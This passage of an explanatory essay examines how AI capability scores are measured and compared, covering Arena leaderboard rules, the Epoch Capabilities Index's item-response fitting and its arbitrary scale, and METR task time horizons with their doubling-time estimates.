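Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use them, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. The abstract of the later conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* keeps the main criticisms, including the estimates of data shares, but refers to Meta only as "one provider".

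Arena has since changed some of its rules. In its reply, it promised to mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. In September 2025 it introduced a broader rule, under which the score of any model that Arena tested anonymously before release stays "preliminary" until the model has enough new votes. Arena now also keeps a public list of retired models. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still mentioned showing new and leading models more often, but the current policy refers only to adjustments for the leaderboard's integrity and users' experience. Developers may still test several private versions and receive the results privately, although Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and set a firm limit, such as three versions at a time.

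### Winning and ability

Being good at chess is nearly the same as being likely to win at it, so a ratio of winning odds is close to a ratio of ability. But even in chess, the ratio depends on the format. A player who wins 60% of single games against an opponent, with no draws, will win 71% of best-of-seven matches. With the same skill, the player leads by 70 Elo points if we rate games and 156 if we rate matches.

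Bradley-Terry strengths describe how often one model beats another, but most work is not a contest. Suppose one model completes 90 of 100 programming jobs, and a second completes 91 and writes slightly more readable code. If voters notice the difference almost every time, the second model may win ten votes for every one it loses. It would then be ten times as strong in the Bradley-Terry sense, but an employer who switched to it would get only one more job done in every hundred. Conversely, a model whose code contains far fewer hidden security flaws may win only half the votes if voters can't see the flaws.

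The odds also depend on how consistent the voters are. If their judgements became half as variable, the log-odds would double and odds of 10 to 1 would become 100 to 1, with no change in the quality of either model's responses. The odds reflect the size of a difference relative to the noise in people's judgements of it, so a small difference that everyone notices can produce a larger rating gap than an important one that few people can detect.

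A company that wants to offer the assistant its customers prefer can reasonably use Arena ratings, provided that its customers and their prompts are like Arena's. But a customer who prefers one assistant every time may prefer it only slightly, so the odds implied by the ratings don't show how much more the customer would pay for it. Voters can also prefer a response that is wrong. When Arena introduced a separate leaderboard for factual accuracy, it defended rewarding good style but worried that a stylish response could hide clear errors.

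## Indices that combine many benchmarks

A benchmark that separates this year's AI models is often too hard for older models, which all score near zero, and soon too easy for newer ones. A combined index merges results from many benchmarks and is meant to put models from different years on one scale. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which GPT-4 scored 125.8 and GPT-5 scored 150.

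### How the ECI links benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the ECI, which they developed with funding from Google DeepMind. It is the two-parameter item response model, with a whole benchmark in place of a single question:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, σ is the logistic curve and α is the benchmark's slope, which corresponds to an item's discrimination.

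The data were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations. Two models with no benchmark in common can be compared through models that were tested on several. Suppose model P scores 80% on one benchmark, where model R scores 50%, and model Q scores 40% on another, where R scores 20%. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, P is 1.39 units above R and Q is 0.98 units above R, so P leads Q by 0.41 units. The software finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. This requires plenty of overlap, so Ho and colleagues left out models with results on fewer than four benchmarks.

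The published index has since grown to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and now includes a range of plausible values for each model.

### Why ratios of ECI values mean nothing

As in the Rasch model, adding the same constant to every C and every D changes no predicted score. Doubling every C and D and halving every slope also leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so someone has to choose the zero and the unit. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch now converts its results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

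| Scale | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 ÷ GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, with WinoGrande at 0 | 1.60 | 2.65 | 1.66 |
| Published index | 125.8 | 150 | 1.19 |
| Published index minus 120 | 5.8 | 30 | 5.17 |

The ratios in the last column don't describe the models. Epoch AI agrees that absolute ECI values are meaningless by themselves and recommends comparing models instead.

Ratios of differences between scores are nearly the same on both scales. In the paper, the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 1.25 times the gap from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 (1.05 against 0.84). In the published index, it is 1.21 times as large (24.2 against 20). The discrepancy comes from differences in the data and the fitting, not from the change of scale.

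### How refits and settings move the values

Refitting the index can change smaller gaps much more. The table covers three of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first row converts the paper's values to index points by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The second and third rows come from an early and a later edition of Epoch AI's index.

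| Source | o1-mini | o1 | o3 | Gain from o1-mini to o1 | Gain from o1 to o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, converted | 138.3 | 141.2 | 146.7 | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| Early index | 136.8 | 140.7 | 144.3 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Later index | 136.6 | 142.7 | 147.1 | 6.0 | 4.4 |

All three fits put the models in the same order. But in the paper, the gain from o1 to o3 is almost twice the earlier gain, while in the early index the two are about equal and in the later index the gain from o1 to o3 is smaller. The later index gives o1-mini a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0, which is too wide to show which gain was larger. Some of the change between fits may also come from settings, since the first two rows use each model's high reasoning setting and the third has a single value per model.

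Changing a model's settings can affect its score as much as a new release does. In the early index, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.1 normally and 142.5 when allowed to reason at length before answering. Epoch later reported that the leading models gained 14 points a year, so this 4.4-point difference is almost a third of a year's progress. More reasoning didn't always raise the score, as GPT-5 scored 150.0 at its medium setting and 149.6 at its high one. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 125.7 and the June version scored 122.2, so the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was either 24 or 28 points, depending on the version of GPT-4.

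Fixing the scores of two anchor models also hides changes in the gap between them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no uncertainty on the index because every refit sets their scores to 130 and 150. If new results widened GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet by a tenth and didn't affect other gaps, GPT-5 would still score 150, and the rescaling would shrink a 10-point gap between two other models to 9.1.

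### The claim that the scale is linear

Epoch describes the ECI as linear and says that, in theory, a 10-point gain from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It also infers faster progress from a steeper trend in the index.

This claim rests on Ho and colleagues' assumption that a benchmark score rises in a straight line with capability, except where the benchmark is too easy or too hard. They chose the logistic curve because it is nearly straight in the middle and flattens smoothly at both ends. Epoch illustrates the curve with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, which tests unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, which tests visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

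| ECI of the model | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Each 5-point step on the ECI adds 10 percentage points on WeirdML and 23 or 24 on ARC-AGI. A 10-point gain multiplies the odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI, whatever the AI model's starting score. Equal gains on the index therefore produce equal changes in log-odds on any given benchmark, if the statistical model behind the index is right.

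When Ho and colleagues included older models, they estimated the capabilities of GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 at 1.01, 1.62 and 2.61 in the paper's units. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.6 times the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found the earlier gain more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the later gain seemed less striking because many notable models were released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that sparse data made the early estimates unreliable. How impressed people are may also not increase linearly with benchmark performance.

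Epoch itself cautions that other things people care about need not be linear in the index. When it launched the ECI, for example, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. For someone who cares about task length, equal gains on the index would then multiply that length by roughly equal factors.

### Unequal slopes

Because slopes differ between benchmarks, a 10-point lead on the ECI corresponds to different performance gaps on different benchmarks, and even the order of difficulty can change. ARC-AGI is harder than WeirdML for a model at 140 but easier for a model at 150. As with individual questions, the index could still be an interval scale, but only if the data meet further conditions, and a good overall fit doesn't show that they do.

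Slopes also determine how much of the scale each benchmark covers. A rise from 20% to 80% corresponds to about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. If WeirdML's slope were 0.10 instead of 0.08, the same rise would correspond to only 28 points. Few benchmarks can distinguish among models at 100 and also among models at 150. Comparing a gain at the bottom of the index with one at the top therefore relies on a chain of benchmarks, and an error in any of their slopes stretches or compresses part of the scale.

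This is most likely at the top of the scale. Ho and colleagues warn that few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores lie on the flat part of the curve. They say this has probably led them to overestimate how difficult these benchmarks are.

### Would another curve do as well?

The logistic curve sets the size of the intervals, and Ho and colleagues tested one alternative in an appendix. Their "clipped linear" curve is a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%:

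score = α(C − D), but never below 0 or above 1

The clipped line and the logistic curve both had 253 adjustable parameters. The clipped line explained slightly more of the variation in scores (R² of 0.868 against 0.864), while the logistic curve did slightly better on the Akaike information criterion, another measure of fit. When fitted to part of the data, the two predicted the rest about equally well.

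The two curves can still give different sizes for the same gain. Suppose one model improves from 50% to 60% on a benchmark and another improves from 85% to 95%. These are equal gains in capability under the clipped line, but under the logistic curve the second is three times as large (1.21 against 0.41 in log-odds). The two curves give closer results if the stronger model also takes harder benchmarks on which it scores near 50%, because both curves are nearly straight there. When benchmarks overlap, the choice of curve therefore probably affects the broad shape of the index less than the gap between two particular models. The appendix compares how well the curves fit the scores, so it doesn't show how much the gaps changed.

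Both curves assume that benchmarks' curves differ only in position and steepness. If each benchmark can have its own increasing curve, we can rescale the index without changing any predicted score, as with other ability scales. For example, replacing each value x with 2 to the power x/10 would make the gain from 140 to 150 sixteen times as large as the gain from 100 to 110.

The best defence of Epoch's scale is that the benchmarks' curves would no longer share one shape after such a rescaling. A scale on which one shape fits every benchmark is simpler and less arbitrary than one that needs a different curve for each. The strength of this defence depends on the evidence that benchmarks do share a shape. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the ECI model had an average R² of 0.81, which is good but does not rule out other shapes. Ho and colleagues also note that guessing can raise the bottom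 of a benchmark's curve and faulty questions can lower its top.

### One average per benchmark

MMLU has about 16,000 questions, but the ECI uses only a model's average score on them. Ho and colleagues chose averages because they wanted to include as many kinds of task as possible, and many benchmarks have no published results for individual questions.

The result therefore depends on what counts as a benchmark. If someone split MMLU into two halves of similar difficulty and entered both, MMLU would have about twice as much weight in the fit, even though no model's answers had changed. An index fitted to individual questions would avoid this problem, and Ho and colleagues recommend developing one.

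The curve relating average score to ability can also have the wrong shape. If we put the averages from the split test of easy and very hard questions through a logistic curve, a rise in ability from 3 to 4 looks 4.6 times as large as a rise from 0 to 1. Benchmarks whose questions are spread more evenly in difficulty cause less distortion, but it is hard to tell from the averages alone how evenly the questions are spread.

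### How the choice of benchmarks tilts the scale

A single capability number also combines different skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, a test of working out where photographs were taken. Several Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Adding more programming tests would therefore tend to raise Claude models' scores relative to those of Gemini models, and adding more tests with images would tend to lower them.

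If newer models improve mainly at programming while evaluators add mainly programming tests, part of any faster rise in the index will come from the new mix of tests. Epoch AI's benchmarks do lean toward programming. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check, and says Epoch hopes to include more benchmarks from outside programming and mathematics.

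Ho and colleagues tested the effect of benchmark choice by repeating their analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random part of their collection. The estimated rate of progress among leading models was usually between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, close to the original estimate of 0.55. The average trend therefore doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. But random subsets of a collection weighted towards mathematics and programming will usually be weighted towards them too, so this test can't detect a bias in the whole collection.

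They also compared benchmarks that leading AI companies had published scores on with benchmarks that had no such scores. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, which is about two and a half months of progress, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences of about this size. This is evidence against widespread tuning to popular tests, but it is weak, partly because a company can tune a model to a benchmark without publishing a score on it.

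The limits of a single index are more obvious when it covers people as well as models. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI but near chance on advanced science questions such as those in GPQA, while many models do the reverse. No single number can rank both people and models correctly on both tests, so the post uses four separate skills. Epoch itself publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general ECI of 155 may have a mathematics value of 160, which means it scores as well on mathematics as we would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160.

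### Weighted averages and other indices

A simpler index takes a weighted average of percentages. LiveBench, one of the tests in the ECI, reports a "global average" of its results in several subjects. If a model scores 90%, 60% and 30% on three benchmarks, its index is 60 with equal weights and 67.5 if the first benchmark counts for half and the others for a quarter each.

The index's weights are visible. If the benchmarks and weights match an employer's work, the index is the share of that work the model will complete. But as a measure of capability, it has the same weakness as the plain averages of models A and B, and it also depends on the choice of weights.

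A weighted average can also change when evaluators swap benchmarks, even if the model stays the same. Suppose they replace the easiest of the three benchmarks with a new one on which the model scores 6%. The model's equally weighted index falls from 60 to 32. The ECI can adjust for the new benchmark's difficulty, and it can compare models that were not tested on every benchmark. But its intervals depend on the assumed curve.

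Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, uses an index closer to the ECI, fitted to 4,605 scores from 782 models. It converts each score to log-odds before fitting a straight line:

log-odds of score = slope × (capability − difficulty) + error

Zhu's method differs from the ECI paper's in how it treats errors. Ho and colleagues minimised errors in percentage points, so a one-point error counted equally anywhere on the scale. Zhu measures errors in log-odds, where a one-point error between 98% and 99% is about 18 times as large as one between 50% and 51%, so scores near 0% or 100% have more influence. Zhu fixes the scale by giving GPQA Diamond a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and uses ten benchmarks to connect older models with newer ones. The resulting ranking is similar to the ECI's, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across 504 models.

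Zhu then tested how far the intervals depend on those ten benchmarks. Six of them had worked differently for models released in different years, perhaps because their questions had leaked into training data. Leaving out the six hardly changed the order of 496 models, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the two versions. But it did change Zhu's estimate of how fast the price of AI fell at constant capability, which depends on the gaps between models. When Zhu treated the capability estimates as exact, the annual fall was 59% with all ten benchmarks and 32% without the six.

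The size of this effect is uncertain. Under the method Zhu had chosen in advance, which allows for errors in the capability estimates, the annual fall changed only from 40% to 29%, and the difference could have been zero. Even so, near-perfect agreement about the order of the models didn't guarantee that the gaps between them would match.

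## Task time horizons and their doubling times

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated chance of success, usually 50%. This length is measured in minutes of human work, so its zero and unit are not arbitrary, unlike those of an index such as the ECI.

### From human timing to a fitted curve

METR starts with tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Time Horizon 1.1, the collection it introduced in January 2026, has 228 of them. The shortest take people about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.

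METR times people doing the tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI models. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person finishes in 1 hour and another in 4, the task's human time is 2 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that people typically made about four attempts at a task, and that METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks without a valid timing.

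Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

log-odds of success = β × (ln h − ln t)

Here t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% horizon, and the slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Without logarithms, the odds of success are (h/t)^β. A model with a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.8 has odds of about 3 to 1 on a one-hour task, so it succeeds 75% of the time. On a 16-hour task, its odds are about 1 to 3.

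With a slope of 1, METR's curve is the Rasch model in its multiplicative form, with the horizon as the AI model's strength and human time as the task's difficulty. An ordinary item response model would estimate each task's difficulty for AI models from their results, but METR assumes that human time measures it. METR also fits a separate slope for each AI model, whereas the ECI has one for each benchmark.

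A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and AI models usually finish such tasks several times faster. A model with that horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. In METR's example, GPT-5 had an estimated horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the AI models in their analysis, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task were either all successes or all failures. That figure would have been about 60% if success depended only on the model, the task's length and chance.

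### The case for measuring capability in minutes

Minutes have a true zero, so "twice the horizon" is meaningful as a statement about minutes. A doubling time, the number of days the leading horizon takes to double, is meaningful in the same way.

A ratio of time horizons refers to something outside AI that most people understand, the time people take to do tasks, whereas a ratio of ECI values or Bradley-Terry strengths does not. The time horizon therefore has the best claim of any score that developers and evaluators now publish to be a cardinal measure, which shows how much more capable one model is than another as well as which is ahead.

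This claim doesn't require precise values. Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, explains in a January 2026 note for METR that task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. A twofold error in one model's horizon is small by comparison. Kwa considers the long-run trend more important than any model's exact horizon.

Horizons also differ between fields. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks, partly because the models perceived screens poorly. But METR found similar exponential trends in other fields. If every model's horizon were 50 times shorter in one field than in another, the ratios between models would be the same in both.

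A ratio of horizons would mean more if each model had a constant chance of failing per minute of human work, as Toby Ord proposed in 2025 (Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). A model with a one-hour horizon would then complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. Doubling the horizon would halve the failure rate per minute, and the ratio between two models' horizons would be the same at every success level. Later analyses found that success falls more slowly on long tasks than this predicts, and Ord concluded in 2026 that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on.

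Zhao shows that a horizon curve can't establish this either, because a mixture of tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose a model's success rate halves every 10 minutes on half of the tasks and every 1,000 minutes on the other half. It completes 75% of 10-minute tasks, 47% of 100-minute tasks and 44% of 200-minute tasks. The overall success rate hardly falls between 100 and 200 minutes, although the failure rate per minute is constant within each task.

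Zhao analyzed repeated attempts at the same tasks in METR's public data and found no model with a clearly falling failure rate. For five leading models on the older collection of tasks, the results suggested a rising rate, but they could also mean that human time is only loosely related to difficulty for AI. It therefore remains unproven that a doubled horizon means a halved failure rate.

### Ratios at other success levels

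Solving METR's equation for the task length gives the horizon at any success rate p:

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, 1/p − 1 is 1/4. The ratio between two models' horizons is therefore

(h₁/h₂) × (1/p − 1)^(1/β₁ − 1/β₂)

At 50%, 1/p − 1 equals 1, so the slopes don't affect the ratio. At any other success rate, the ratio stays at h₁/h₂ only if the slopes are equal. Suppose model M has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6, while model N has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.8.

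| Success rate | M's horizon | N's horizon | M ÷ N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80.6 hours | 22.6 hours | 3.6 |
| 50% | 8 hours | 4 hours | 2.0 |
| 80% | 0.79 hours | 0.71 hours | 1.1 |
| 90% | 0.21 hours | 0.26 hours | 0.8 |

Model M's time horizon is twice model N's at a 50% success rate but only 12% longer at 80%, and N's is longer at 90%. Each of these ratios is a meaningful comparison of minutes, but any single figure for how much more capable M is depends on the success rate chosen.

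In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon METR had measured, at 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as older models', according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. But both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, and METR warns that better results on very long tasks can make that curve shallower and so lower the 80% horizon, even if the model does no worse on short tasks.

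Some users need success rates of 98% or more, but METR has far too little data to measure time horizons at those rates. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. Fewer than 1% of those tasks could have faults, because otherwise every model might appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

Another stricter standard requires several successes on the same task. Zhao cites an estimate by Merlet Echavarría that the horizon at which four attempts all succeed is on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one. If that factor were the same for every model, the stricter standard would not change the ratios between models' horizons.

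### METR's comparison of curves

METR's March 2026 correction removed a penalty on steep slopes, which had made every curve slightly too shallow. The change affected recent models more than older ones. In a research note that month, Alexander Barry of METR examined how much other reasonable choices would matter.

Barry found that failures on easy tasks can distort the whole curve. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail them, which makes the fitted curve shallower. When he changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. But its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. A longer 50% horizon therefore doesn't always reflect better performance.

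He also tried about ten other ways of relating success to task length. Some gave every model a small chance of failing even the easiest tasks, some used curves with a different shape, and some assumed no particular shape. For Opus 4.6, the estimated horizons varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. Most of the alternatives shortened recent models' 50% horizons, by up to 35%, and many lengthened their 80% horizons. If a new model's horizon falls by 35% and an old model's stays the same, a ratio of 60 between them becomes 39.

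To compare the methods, Barry left out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicted each model's results on it from the rest. The logistic curve with a common slope for all AI models predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a common slope beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy.

This result supports comparing models by ratios, because with a common slope the ratio between two models' time horizons is the same at every success level. But it doesn't establish that the true slopes are equal. Barry interprets it to mean that estimating a separate slope for each AI model adds more noise than useful information, and a larger set of tasks might reveal real differences.

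The choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. Excluding the tasks that METR has made public lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, but changes most models' horizons by only 5 to 10%. Almost all of the drop comes from a handful of optimisation tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. METR has few tasks that the best models fail, so it can't set a firm upper limit on their horizons. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR has since labelled all Time Horizon 1.1 measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

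### Errors in the human times

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for timing a small and biased sample of people. This bias distorts the ratio between two models' horizons only if it changes the times for short and long tasks by different factors. For example, if an older model has a horizon of 4 minutes and a newer one a horizon of 4 hours, the ratio is 60, and it would still be 60 if correcting the bias halved both horizons.

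| People who set the times | Older model | Newer model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's sample | 4 minutes | 4 hours | 60 |
| Twice as fast on every task | 2 minutes | 2 hours | 60 |
| Twice as fast on long tasks only | 4 minutes | 2 hours | 30 |

METR's workers come to each task without the background knowledge of someone who does that kind of work every day, so METR thinks its times are probably too long for such experts. If experts were faster by the same factor on every task, using their times would only change the unit and leave ratios the same. But if their knowledge saves a larger share of the time on long tasks, ratios based on their times would be smaller.

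METR's rules for combining times may also affect long and short tasks differently. Using the arithmetic mean of the successful times instead of the geometric mean would raise them by about 25% on average. If the increase were similar at all task lengths, this would be close to a change of unit. METR also leaves out failed attempts. If it instead counted a person who gave up after six hours as evidence that the task takes more than six hours, the measured times would be longer, probably most for the longest tasks, which people are more likely to abandon.

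The task times are also noisy. According to Barry's analysis for METR, about 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and about 80% of experts' estimates fall within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are likely to be too high by chance, which inflates the best models' horizons. Barry estimated the size of this effect by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. The correction would lower leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but he could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%. A simpler check, capping all times at 8 hours, lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%.

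### Doubling times

METR estimates a doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates. Changing the horizons' unit moves the line up or down but doesn't change its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. An error in one model's horizon affects this estimate less than it affects a comparison of two models. But the estimate depends on which tasks and years METR includes. Below, "old" means the collection of 170 tasks and "new" means Time Horizon 1.1. The figures come from METR's January 2026 release.

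| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The 2019 figure for the new tasks uses the old horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest. For models since 2023, the doubling time is about a fifth shorter on the new tasks, which gives about a quarter more doublings a year, although METR describes progress as 20% more rapid. The 95% intervals for the two doubling times overlap, running from 129 to 211 days on the old tasks and from 107 to 161 days on the new ones.

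The new tasks lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. GPT-5's horizon is 61 times GPT-4's on the new tasks, compared with 26 times on the old ones (138 minutes against 5.4). METR thinks the two sets of tasks probably differ slightly in their mix of difficulty, so they measure slightly different trends.

The software that runs the tests can affect the ratio between two models' horizons. METR ran the old tasks in both its former system and its new one. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 13 times GPT-4o's in the former system (122 minutes against 9.2) and 27 times in the new one (164 minutes against 6.0). Random variation between runs probably explains part of the difference between these ratios. When METR repeated the comparison with three models on the new tasks, the two systems gave very similar horizons.

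Errors in estimates of how long tasks take humans usually have little effect on a long-run doubling time. A 10,000-fold range contains about 13 doublings. If the error grew steadily with task length until METR overstated the times for the longest tasks by a factor of two relative to the shortest, it would add one spurious doubling to those 13. The estimated doubling time would then be about 7% too short.

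The effect is larger over a short period. An 89-day doubling time gives about 8.2 doublings in two years. If one of those doublings came from overestimating how long the longest tasks take humans, the true doubling time would be 101 days. This could easily happen, since METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or more. In a note for METR, Kwa passes on a colleague's warning that systematic errors in these estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

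### Whether equal multiples are equal gains

Ratios of minutes don't show how gains in capability compare. In Time Horizon 1.1's first results, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes. Opus 4.6 later had a horizon of 719 minutes. The March correction could only have lowered the earlier figure, so the gain was at least 399 minutes. If each minute represented the same amount of capability, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress from a horizon of zero to Opus 4.5.

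Few people would accept that, and the usual alternative is to count each doubling as an equal gain. By that count, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was about 1.2 doublings, compared with 6.5 from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. The argument for counting doublings is that the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. For example, if each digit on a combination lock adds one unit of difficulty, each added unit multiplies the time needed to try every code by ten.

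The argument for an exponential relation depends on the kind of work. If each wheel of a combination lock clicks at the right digit, going from two wheels to three increases the time by only half. METR excludes the clearest cases of tasks that are long without being difficult, because it counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. This makes an exponential relation more plausible for METR's tasks, but not certain.

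Nguyen and Fithian tested the relation on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, shared by all the AI models, that had to rise or stay level as tasks got longer. The fuller of their two versions also let each task be harder or easier than its length would predict. Similar tasks could share part of that difference, and the method accounted for the high agreement between repeated attempts.

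The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, where a task's length is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Suppose, for example, that difficulty rises by 0.5 in log-odds between 3-minute and 30-minute tasks, and by 2 between 30-minute and 5-hour tasks. A model then needs to improve its odds of success on every task by a factor of 1.6 to move its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes, and by a factor of 7.4 to move it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

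Nguyen and Fithian checked their methods by predicting results on families of tasks left out of the fit. Both versions of the flexible curve did better than the straight line with a common slope on all 12 combinations of four accuracy measures and three ways of weighting the tasks. Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these models' new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For most individual models, the improvement could have been due to chance. The straight line and the flexible curves nearly coincided for the strongest models, so the finding is little help in judging the size of recent gains.

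Comparing the two tenfold steps also assumes an interval scale of difficulty, which the logistic curve supplies. But this comparison is better evidence than most comparisons of gaps, because 3-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI models. If they were exactly equally hard, they would remain so under every increasing transformation of difficulty. Since they are nearly so, a transformation could make the two steps the same size only by greatly stretching the small part of the scale between them.

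Nguyen and Fithian, however, found that METR's published horizons track ability closely. Their method gives each AI model an ability in log-odds, as the Rasch model does. With the best-fitting zero and unit, these abilities matched the logarithms of the leading models' METR horizons with an R² of 0.996. Equal multiples on METR's chart are therefore nearly equal gains in log-odds, even where the flexible curve is flat.

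METR fits a straight line through the flat region, using a model's results on tasks of every length. The resulting value therefore reflects overall ability more than the task length at which the model actually succeeds half the time. In the flat region, a value can represent true minutes or equal gains in ability, but not both. Nguyen and Fithian argue that if the relation isn't a straight line, METR's value is still a useful measure of ability but shouldn't be called a time horizon.

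The close match doesn't establish that the gains are equal in any deeper sense, because both methods use the logistic curve and the same results, and another curve could change the intervals in both. An R² of 0.996 also allows local differences. It implies a typical error of about 6% of the spread in the logarithms. If that spread is four doublings, the error is a quarter of a doubling, or about 19% in minutes.

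Equal multiples of the horizon are not equal gains in useful work either. If model M's horizon doubled from 8 to 16 hours with the same slope, its success rate on one-hour tasks would rise from 78% to 84%, so an employer with only one-hour tasks would get 8% more of them done. METR similarly notes that an AI model that needs half as many human interventions may fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer. A company's own tasks may also be harder for AI than METR's, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026.

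### METR's November 2026 update

METR changed its approach in November 2026. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presents evidence from public AI models on skills that could speed up AI research, and includes diagnostics for the time horizon. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, says that METR added more open-ended tasks and others estimated to take people far longer than the original ones.

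According to that summary, some capabilities are still improving exponentially. It gives the doubling time on the earlier chart as four months, close to METR's 131 days for models since 2023 but much shorter than the seven months METR reported for 2019 to 2025.

Longer tasks should help METR set upper limits on the best models' horizons, but they make the human times harder to check, because few people can repeat a task that takes weeks. Longer tasks may also change what a doubling means. Nguyen and Fithian had warned in October that difficulty might not keep rising linearly with the logarithm of human time for tasks longer than the existing ones. If the relation has another flat region at several days, horizons could double rapidly there with little gain in ability. In a steep region, each doubling would require a larger gain in ability.

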